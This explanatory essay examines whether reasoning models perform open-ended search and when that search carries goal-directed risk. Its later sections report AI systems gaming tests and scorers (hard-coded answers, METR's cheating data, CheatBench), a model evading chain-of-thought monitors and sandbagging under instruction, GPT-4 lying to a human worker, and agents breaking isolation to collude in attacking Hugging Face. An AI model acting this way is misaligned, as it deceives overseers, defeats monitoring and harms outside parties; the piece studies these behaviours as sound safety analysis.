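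A model's written reasoning is a search only if the model tries options and drops the ones that fail. Simplifying a fraction isn't a search, because each line follows from the one before. Programmers don't write the search procedure into a reasoning model, so it has to come from training.

### Training on checked answers

The usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the model's answers and no person has to rate them. In a common version called GRPO, each update has four steps:

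1. The model writes a group of complete solutions to the same problem, for example eight, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A checking program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program calculates each solution's *advantage*, which is (reward − group average)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).
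4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more probable, and those of the other solutions less probable.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has more influence. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some developers penalize the model for moving away from the base policy, which makes the result resemble exponential tilting.

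DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, received rewards for a correct answer and for the required format. Its developers didn't grade the reasoning, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026). *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whichever steps led to the result. If a successful solution includes a long detour, the training update makes the detour more likely too. Detours that often end in wrong answers should become rarer over many updates, but the signal for any one step is weak.

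### A search written out in tokens

In the game Countdown, a player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 7 and 8, and the target is 30. A reasoning model might write:

1. "3 × 8 = 24, which leaves 5, 7 and 24."
2. "24 + 5 + 7 = 36, too high."
3. "24 + 7 − 5 = 26, too low."
4. "Multiplying 3 by 8 doesn't seem to help. Try 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves 3, 8 and 35."
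5. "35 − 8 = 27, and 27 + 3 = 30. That works."

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,152 possible paths through a game with four numbers. The player chooses one of 6 pairs and one of 4 operations, then one of 3 pairs and one of 4 operations, then one of 4 operations for the last pair. After "3 × 8 = 24", 48 paths remain. The model in this example tried two of them and gave up. None of the other 46 reaches 30, so giving up was right, but the model hadn't established that. It relied on a learned judgement about when to stop pursuing an idea.

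Training shaped every part of this search. The *generator* proposes 3 × 8, the *evaluator* marks 36 as too high and the whole approach as unpromising, and the *stopping rule* ends work on that approach and later ends the search. A single network does all three jobs by predicting tokens. The program around it only samples each token, appends it to the text and enforces a maximum length.

The criterion comes partly from the prompt. If the target were 26, a model that was really checking its results would stop at the third line. Changing one number would therefore redirect the search, much as reversing the sign of a score redirects the tic-tac-toe program. Such a search is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' learned optimizer than anything researchers have found inside Leela, because both the alternatives and the target appear in the text. But many tasks have no exact target. A model choosing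 between two essay outlines has to supply much of the score itself, and its developers can't look up what that score favours.

### No fixed branches, depth or subproblems

A search is *open-ended* if no programmer has fixed its branching factor (how many options it considers at each point), its depth (how many steps it follows) or the subproblems it solves. The following table compares the reasoning model with three programmed searches. The first is *depth-first search*, which follows one path to its end, then returns to the most recent point with an untried option.

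| System | What proposes steps? | What judges them? | What determines where to look next? | What ends the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | A fixed list of operations | A comparison with the target | A fixed rule for going back | A solution, or no options left |
| AlphaZero | The rules and a learned prior | A learned value | A programmed formula | A set number of simulations |
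| Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 | The language model | The language model, when prompted | A program that keeps the five best | A set number of steps |
| Reasoning model | The model | The model | The model | The model, within a token limit |

Tree of Thoughts already used a learned generator and evaluator, but its program determined when the model proposed options and when it judged them. A reasoning model can vary how many options it proposes and how often it checks a result, if at all, and it can break a problem into parts that nobody specified in advance.

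Open-ended search still has limits. Countdown has only 1,152 paths, however freely a model explores them, and developers cap the length of the written reasoning. But in a mathematical proof or a large program, the model also has to generate the options, so the range of the search depends on which ones it produces. A model with tools can also act during the search, which makes conduct outside the assigned task possible.

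### Is the working really a search?

Xiang and colleagues argue that ordinary training text teaches models to write solutions but not to find them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point in a set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to prove that some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes only a few sentences. It begins with a line that splits the points roughly in half, a step that makes little sense to anyone who doesn't already know the rest. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem, after a lot of geometric experimenting. Accounts of the approaches that failed are harder to find online than the solution itself.

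Xiang and colleagues call the missing exploration *Meta Chain-of-Thought* and argue that OpenAI's o1 models write it out as they work. On a set of competition problems, o1 did better than other models, and its lead mostly grew with difficulty. The other models' solutions were about as long as human ones. These results are consistent with search, but also with any other method that benefits from more computation.

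A more direct approach is to analyse the working itself. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models 21 kinds of logic puzzle, split their working into separate claims, checked the claims against the puzzle, and linked each one to the claims it followed from. One model solved the same puzzle twice, going fairly directly from its observations to the answer the first time and exploring much more widely the second time. The models also wrote more on harder puzzles. Kimi K2 averaged about 10,600 tokens on trivial puzzles and 61,300 on the hardest, though it solved only 1 per cent of the hardest ones. Much of the extra text was verification. This is good evidence that the models' working is open-ended, but weaker evidence that every written check affected the answer.

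Qin and colleagues tested whether a long search in one text is better than several separate attempts. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown and on *Sudoku*, in which a player fills a grid with digits under constraints. For each game, one model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, including the dead ends, and a second learned only from correct solutions. When tested, the first model searched within one text, while the second wrote many independent attempts and succeeded if any was right.

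With the same amount of computation, the backtracking model did worse than the model without backtracking on Countdown and better on Sudoku. The Countdown model had copied the inefficient search of the program that produced its training records. It made many mistakes on the same problems as that program, whereas the model without backtracking solved most of its problems in fewer than ten attempts. Long texts also need a lot of computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Reinforcement learning then improved the backtracking models at every level of computation, and they found new strategies. A model can therefore run a search in text, but copying another program's search may be a poor way to learn to do it.

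### Learning to go back

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that training on final results can teach a model to backtrack in a simplified world. A path leads to a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has K stages, and each stage consists of two points joined by L parallel links. A model that takes a wrong branch has to go all the way back to the fork.

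One version of the model imitates perfect routes, which never backtrack, so it still chooses at random on its way back from a dead end. At the near end of each stage, one link leads back towards the fork and L links lead into the stage again. If L is 5, the model continues its retreat with probability 1/6 and otherwise heads back towards the dead end. The other version learns by reinforcement, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for route length. It makes wrong turns during training, so it practises coming back from them.

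The expected number of steps grows in proportion to W × K after reinforcement learning and W × Lᴷ after imitation. With three branches (W), ten stages (K) and five links (L), these quantities are 30 and about 29 million, ignoring constant factors. A model that imitates the reinforcement-trained model's routes, including its wrong turns, becomes just as efficient, so the advantage doesn't depend on the reward alone.

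The proof covers less of the search than the Countdown example does. Wei and Kim's model doesn't use the target when it chooses a step, and a checker stops it when it reaches the target. The model learns to retreat from dead ends, but not to judge which branch looks promising or to recognize a solution.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) looked for changes inside language models during this kind of training by comparing which attention heads were active in the original and trained models. Training on written solutions steadily added active heads, most of which remained. Reinforcement learning activated a few, then kept or dropped them, and the number of newly active heads rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues call this a "dynamic search mode", but it refers to the training procedure's search for useful parameters and doesn't show that the finished model searches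 when used.

Switching off the new heads also had mixed effects in two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The smaller model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 26.6 to 16.6 per cent, while the larger model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. Each test has only 30 problems, so these are changes of three and four problems. The heads matter to some calculations, but nobody has shown that they propose, compare or abandon options.

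### New abilities or better odds?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning behaviours as arising from reinforcement learning without anyone programming them. But the base model, before that training, may already produce the same reasoning occasionally. Researchers test this by giving each model many attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

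1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For example, suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 per cent at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5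 per cent, while pass@256 fell.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest school maths problems that each model could solve. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. The results for programming were similar, and guessed code is unlikely to pass every test. On some very hard competition problems, the base model's correct solutions were already long and included checks on its own work. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made an existing kind of search more frequent.

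They also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. This is weaker evidence that training adds nothing new, because it comes from only two problems.

### How training can lose a solution

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how reinforcement can make a model lose solutions that the checker would have rewarded. Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability 0.002. With 256 attempts, it has about a 40 per cent chance of success. But training draws only eight attempts at a time, and 98.4 per cent of such groups contain no right answer. Those groups give no direct signal for the problem, while updates from other problems still change the shared parameters. These updates may make the rare solution even less likely before training has reinforced it often enough.

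Zhou tested a remedy on a 7-billion-parameter model. For each problem, the training program first draws eight solutions from the base model. If none is right, it replaces the usual update for that problem with a penalty for leaving the base policy; otherwise, training continues as usual. Over three training runs, this improved results over ordinary GRPO with both single and many attempts. When Yue and colleagues instead applied a weak penalty to every problem, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, so which problems the penalty applies to may matter more than whether there is one.

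Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, makes the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, every gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of solving at least one problem. The proof treats the model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies. Suppose algebra solves six problems out of ten, geometry solves the other four, and the model uses each half the time. Pass@1 is 0.5. If training raises the share of algebra to 0.9, pass@1 rises to 0.58, but the chance of solving each geometry problem falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With only two attempts per problem, the original model has the higher success rate, 0.75 compared with 0.67.

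The theorem assumes that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can. Liu shows that the trade-off can disappear if one strategy is good at nearly everything, and a search in text could be such a strategy. A model that tries algebra and switches to geometry when algebra fails could solve all ten problems in a single attempt. Making that strategy more common would improve every result. The proof also assumes that training changes only how often the model uses each strategy, not how well it works, so it can't show whether training creates better strategies.

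Qin and colleagues' results support this distinction. After reinforcement learning, the model trained only on correct solutions did better with one attempt per problem but worse with many, while the backtracking model improved at every compute budget.

### Evidence that training can extend the range

NVIDIA researchers reported in 2025 that ProRL, their method of continuing reinforcement learning for much longer, could expand the range of problems a model can solve. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse. The successor method, BroRL, uses more attempts per problem. Zhou's argument suggests why this could help. A solution with a probability of 0.002 appears in only 1.6 per cent of groups of eight attempts, but in 64 per cent of groups of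 512.

Another approach supplies a few examples of what the model can't yet do. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They then trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and finally applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

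This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account, because they also found that imitating a stronger model extends what a model can solve. It suggests that very little imitation may be enough. The three rounds supplied only about 60 solutions in all, too few to cover most of the test problems, so the models probably learned a more general way of working, which reinforcement then made reliable.

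### What many attempts can and can't show

A base model that solves a problem within 256 attempts can produce the right solution, but it may be unable to identify which attempt is right. Pass@k still counts the problem as solved, because the checker finds the correct attempt. A user who has no checker and reads only one answer benefits from an increase in pass@1, whether or not the ability is new.

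If the trained model wins at 256 attempts, it has solved problems that the base model didn't solve in as many attempts, but this doesn't prove that the base model would never solve them. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Similarly, the model that imitates perfect routes in Wei and Kim's world will eventually reach the target, but it may need millions of times as many steps. When success takes that long, saying that the ability was already there has little practical meaning.

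Improvements at each step also compound over long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.5 to 0.95, the chance of completing the task rises from about one in a million to 36 per cent. Before training, the model could already do each step half the time, but even 256 attempts at the whole task would almost certainly have failed.

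The experiments with negative results mostly used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and relatively short training runs. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model could overtake its base model with more training. Their evidence is strong for the methods they tested, but it doesn't establish a limit for the much larger systems companies now train.

### The working as a record of the computation

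Written reasoning is part of a model's computation, because later forward passes read it. But every pass also does calculations that never appear as text. Qin and colleagues showed this with another version of their Countdown model, which learned from search records that left out one intermediate step. It did about as well as the model that made many independent attempts, and better than the original backtracking model. It had apparently learned to do the missing step internally.

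The record can also include steps the model didn't need. A model might find 5 × 7 − 8 + 3 = 30 within its first few passes and still write out a failed attempt with 3 × 8, because successful solutions in training often included failed attempts. To test this, an experimenter could change "35 − 8 = 27" to "35 − 8 = 26" and let the model continue. If it then wrote "26 + 3 = 29", it was using the number in the text. If it still reached 30, it may have found the answer without using that number, or it may have noticed the error.

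Many developers read a model's written reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is how well this works. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its new model GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability was lower than in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

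OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that one measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which it takes as a sign that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Most of these findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

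The findings make it unsafe to treat a model's written reasoning as a complete account of its criterion for choosing between options, which is what an outside observer of an open-ended search most needs to know. A drop in monitorability doesn't show that the search has moved out of the text, though, since a model could write down every option it tries and leave out only why it prefers one.

Design changes could also move more of the search out of the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can do more computation for each token it writes. The number of loops affects how much a model has to write down, because a chain of dependent steps too long for the loops on one token would still have to pass through the text. The safety experts in the report were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning is completely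 unreadable. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

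## Which forms of internal choice could carry goal-directed risk

*Goal-directed risk* is the risk that a system will find and pursue harmful means to an end. It differs from the risk of simple error. Suppose a controller is meant to keep a reservoir at 5 metres, but its sensor reads 2 metres too low. The controller will pump until the water reaches 7 metres, which might cause a flood. But if someone switches off the pump, the controller won't look for another way to raise the water, and an engineer who knows about the sensor's error can predict everything it will do.

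### The argument in four premises

Karnofsky asked whether a program executes its results, Hubinger and colleagues worried about learned criteria, and Bostrom imagined software that acquires more computers. An argument that combines these concerns holds that goal-directed risk requires four things:

1. Something compares options by their effects beyond the output itself.
2. The criterion for that comparison can depart from what the designers intended.
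3. The range of options is wide enough to include means that nobody foresaw.
4. The result reaches the world through a tool or a person.

If the premises are right, a mechanism that lacks any one of these four can't carry goal-directed risk by itself. A system with all four isn't necessarily dangerous, because its criterion may be good or people may stop its harmful plans. The table applies the five questions about alternatives, criterion, object, range and reach to each mechanism.

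| Mechanism | Compares alternatives at run time? | Criterion | Object | Can it extend its range? | Direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No, it weights every token by a formula | Learned match of query and key | Activations | No | The rest of the network |
| Expert router | Only by scores computed before the experts run | Learned scores, sometimes adjusted for load | Parts of the network | No | The rest of the network |
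| Early exit | No, it applies a stopping rule | Confidence or a learned halting value | Amount of computation | No, programmers set a maximum | The rest of the network |
| Beam search | Yes | Usually likelihood | Partial texts | No, programmers set the width | A reader or another program |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Yes | Learned from people's ratings | Complete texts | Only to what the base policy can write | A reader or another program |
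| Network distilled from a search | Not necessarily | The search's criterion, absorbed in training | Outputs | Only as far as it generalizes | Depends on its use |
| AlphaZero's tree search | Yes | Predicted result of the game | Board positions | No, only legal moves | A move in a game |
| Sokoban network's internal search | Yes, between competing paths | Learned path strength | Future moves | No | A move in a game |
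| Planner that predicts renewals | Yes | Predicted renewals | Customers' reactions | Only if something writes new replies | Customers |
| Web agent that predicts outcomes | Yes | A judge's score | Predicted pages, sometimes people's responses | Yes, if it can find new sites and tools | Websites and their users |
| Reasoning model without tools | Often, in its written working | Partly the prompt, partly learned | Ideas, partial answers or predicted effects | Yes, it writes its own options | A reader |
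| Reasoning model with tools | Often, as above | As above | Also the results of its actions | Yes, and tools can add information and resources | Files, websites, people and other agents |

Attention, expert routing and early exit don't meet the first condition. AlphaZero compares moves by their consequences, but only within the game, and the kinds of moves it can make are fixed. A reasoning model with tools can meet all four conditions, but often doesn't. For example, a model that uses a calculator to simplify a fraction isn't comparing effects on anything outside the problem.

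### Harm without a search at run time

A guided missile that steers by formula can destroy a house without comparing any options. Demski's severely misaligned controller, which never plans to deceive anyone, would be a more worrying case. However, *Selection vs Control* includes the caveat that nobody yet understands learned optimizers well enough to be confident about such claims.

One could reply that effective controllers often come from a search, as Demski observes. For plants, that search was evolution. Out of an enormous number of plants, the survivors inherited responses that had worked, so the comparison of effects happened before any particular plant started to grow. This reply is better than saying that harm from a controller is always a kind of error. That works for the reservoir, but less well for a controller as complicated as a plant, which responds to obstacles in many ways.

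A distilled policy has a similar history. If engineers trained a network to copy the planner that sent customers a false warning about their files, the network could send the same warning without comparing any replies. So the first premise has to cover comparisons made during training as well as at run time. That makes the premise harder to check, because an engineer can't tell from the finished program how the system was trained.

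When the search happens still affects the risk. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that if the solved examples give little weight to unsafe behaviour, more computation and better algorithms should make an amortized system safer, because it will model those examples more accurately. If the examples come from the renewals planner, the same reasoning implies the opposite, because a more accurate copy would deceive customers more reliably. But the copy would have trouble finding a new deception if the first one stopped working.

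Many systems may combine learned responses with planning. Millidge cites research in cognitive science suggesting that people mostly act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, but can plan when a task is new and they have the energy. He expects advanced AI to combine the two as well, relying mostly on learned responses. Testing such a system on familiar tasks might reveal its habits but very little about the plans it would make in a new situation.

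### Criteria that leave something out

A criterion can also cause harm even when it measures exactly what its designers asked for. The software company wanted renewals, and the false warning produced them. The company presumably also wanted to avoid lying to customers, but its score didn't measure that. If its managers were happy to lie, the program would be doing what they intended, and the problem would be misuse.

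Cohen and colleagues cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, maximizing a score that omits some of what people value can make the overall result arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose a help desk has 10 hours to divide between answering quickly and answering carefully, and the true value is the product of the hours spent on each. Five hours of each gives a value of 25. If the score counts only the hours spent on speed, a search that compares a 5–5 split with a 6–4 split will choose the second, and the value will fall to 24. A search over every split will put all 10 hours into speed, and the value will fall to zero. A small omission can therefore do much more harm when the search is stronger.

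Designers who score only the text to avoid this problem may still reward effects on readers indirectly, as with the customer-reply scorer trained on past renewals. Cohen and colleagues give the real example of systems that choose which links to show on social media. These systems have succeeded in getting more clicks, but they have also affected people in ways their designers never intended. A click carries almost no information about the user's state of mind, but it is still a reaction, so a system that learns from clicks learns what provokes them.

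A criterion can fail to serve its purpose even when it doesn't depend on human reactions. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which accompanies their book on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally made a program pass its tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the general problem. They argue that current training rewards cheating that goes unnoticed, and that systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this.

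The first claim follows from how reinforcement learning works, at least when the checker accepts a cheat and the model finds it during training. The second is a prediction about a trend, and a few striking cases don't establish how strong that trend is. A model might learn a narrow habit of cheating on tests without becoming more persistent or ambitious in general.

### Options that nobody can check in advance

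The false warning was one of three candidate replies, so a plan can be harmful even if people could have foreseen it. A person can read three replies and remove the false one, but if a language model wrote 10,000, checking them at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours. The third premise is therefore better understood as being about whether people can check the options before the system chooses.

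The breadth of current models' abilities is also open to question. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but remain weaker at those that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

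These weaknesses suggest that models would struggle with a plan whose success took months to become clear. They give less reason to expect that models would struggle to find ways around an automatic scorer. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result immediately, and an attempt to fool a scorer often gets that kind of feedback. A model could therefore be good at finding such shortcuts but poor at choosing a research project.

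### A reader as a channel

Karnofsky's tool displays its result and leaves the action to a person. But people act on what they read, so almost any system with users can have some effect on the world. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes how GPT-4, needing to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, told a human worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment. In cases like this, the system acts through a person instead of a software tool.

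This objection weakens the fourth premise, but the premise still has some force because a person can refuse a suggestion. Suppose a system makes 10 harmful suggestions and readers reject 9 of them. Then one gets through, compared with all 10 if a program carries out every suggestion automatically.

That calculation assumes the harmful suggestions are accidents. If a search scores suggestions by how readers will react, it will favour the harmful ones that readers miss, so readers will catch fewer than nine in ten. Human review is therefore a better safeguard against errors than against a system that selects for approval. Reviewers need an independent way to check what they read, such as looking up whether cancelling an account deletes its files.

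### Parts and wholes

Suppose two companies use the same mixture-of-experts language model. The first uses it in a program that picks the most accurate reply to each customer, and the second uses it in a planner that tries to increase renewals. In both programs, a router sends words about deleted files to the same experts. In the second, this routing helps the planner predict that customers will believe a false warning that their files will be deleted.

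The router helps the planner pursue its goal but has no goal of its own. It makes the same calculation in both programs, and nothing in its parameters refers to renewals. An inspector could correctly conclude that the router carries no goal-directed risk and still not know whether the planner does. Conversely, a harmful criterion in the planner does not make the router an agent with the same criterion.

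The case is harder if the second company trained its router further, using reinforcement learning to reward renewals. That training would have shaped the router by comparing effects in the world, which seems to satisfy the amended first premise. But a reward in training isn't enough to give a router a goal. If an engineer moved that router into a program with different experts, its scores might no longer increase renewals.

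A system can also contain several searches with different criteria. *Selection vs Control* describes search methods that model which options are worth testing and could then run a smaller search to plan the next test. The smaller search looks for the most informative test, while the larger one looks for the best final result. In the renewals example, an inner search might pick the customers whose replies to a trial message would be most informative. Someone who inspected only that search would see that it selects for information, but not that the company would use the answers to mislead people.

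It therefore makes sense to start with the largest system that acts as a unit, including its tools and memory, and then examine what each part contributes. A fault in one part can make the whole system more dangerous, but changing the selection criterion, limiting the tools or reviewing the actions addresses the risk more directly than looking for a goal in every router.

### Cheating on long tasks

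In a June report, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model with access to tools. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow.

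| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure anything near 270 hours, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run inside the same type of program. It also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

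The results are good evidence for the second premise, since the model often did what would raise its score instead of what it was instructed to do. They also support the third, because the shortcuts included some that the task designers had failed to block. But a high rate of cheating doesn't show whether a model compared an honest method with a dishonest one or repeated something that had worked in training.

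METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

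The agents' main motive appeared to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, not stealing answers. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended because of an unnoticed fault. They looked for another way to get a passing score, and Hugging Face seemed likely to have useful information. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

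If the agents' written reasoning is reasonably accurate, the incident meets all four conditions. The agents compared actions partly by what those actions would reveal about the scorer, their aim of passing differed from their instructions, they found methods that OpenAI hadn't foreseen, and their tools reached another company's computers.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI hadn't included that check, and the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Like the route planner with a map of the wrong city, they were searching with a mistaken model, but their mistake made the consequences worse because it gave them a reason to keep looking for information they didn't need.

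According to Wijk and colleagues, the group achieved things that no agent could have done alone, so testing one agent by itself would have underestimated what the group could do. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to provide information for the others, and an agent's score on its own task doesn't explain why it would take that risk. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

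The evidence has important limits. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent, so the incident is better evidence about the research model than about the one OpenAI had released. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes and tended to accept the attacking agents' account of events. The investigators couldn't rule out that some of this analysis was deliberately misleading.

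### Run-time search, trained disposition or tool access

At least three explanations fit the agents' conduct in July, and all could be partly true. The agents may have worked out at run time that an attack would help them pass. Training may have given them a disposition to look for shortcuts or to cooperate with other agents, which they applied without much comparison of alternatives. Or their access may have mattered most, since many agents ran at the same time, some with budgets large enough for several days of work, and their tools let them reach more than OpenAI intended.

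Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. One researcher told them that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why so many followed one another's requests. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misconduct can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. Without that information, a disposition learned in training can look the same as a plan formed at run time.

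A newer comparison of models suggests that training matters a good deal. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed CheatBench to measure how often models take improper shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. This range is evidence that training for ability doesn't have to produce a similar amount of cheating in every model. But the models differ in more than their training for honesty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

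Mantas Mazeika, one of the test's developers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. An instruction doesn't change a model's parameters or its tools, so neither a fixed disposition nor access to tools can fully explain the change. The model might consider the instruction when comparing options, or it might have learned a different habit for prompts that contain one.

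Researchers could separate the explanations better by changing one thing at a time in a contained test. Removing a tool while keeping the model and task the same would show how much of the behavior depends on that tool. Limiting the written reasoning would show how much depends on reasoning in text, though a model could still search internally. They could also use a version of Kenton and colleagues' causal test, in which a shortcut no longer improves the score and the agent knows this. An agent that kept taking the shortcut would probably be acting from habit. If it stopped, the researchers could try a scoring rule unlike any in its training, which a planner should handle better than a network that only repeats learned responses.

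Outsiders can't run such experiments without access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could read what the internal research model had written in July, but they couldn't give it a new task, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it either.
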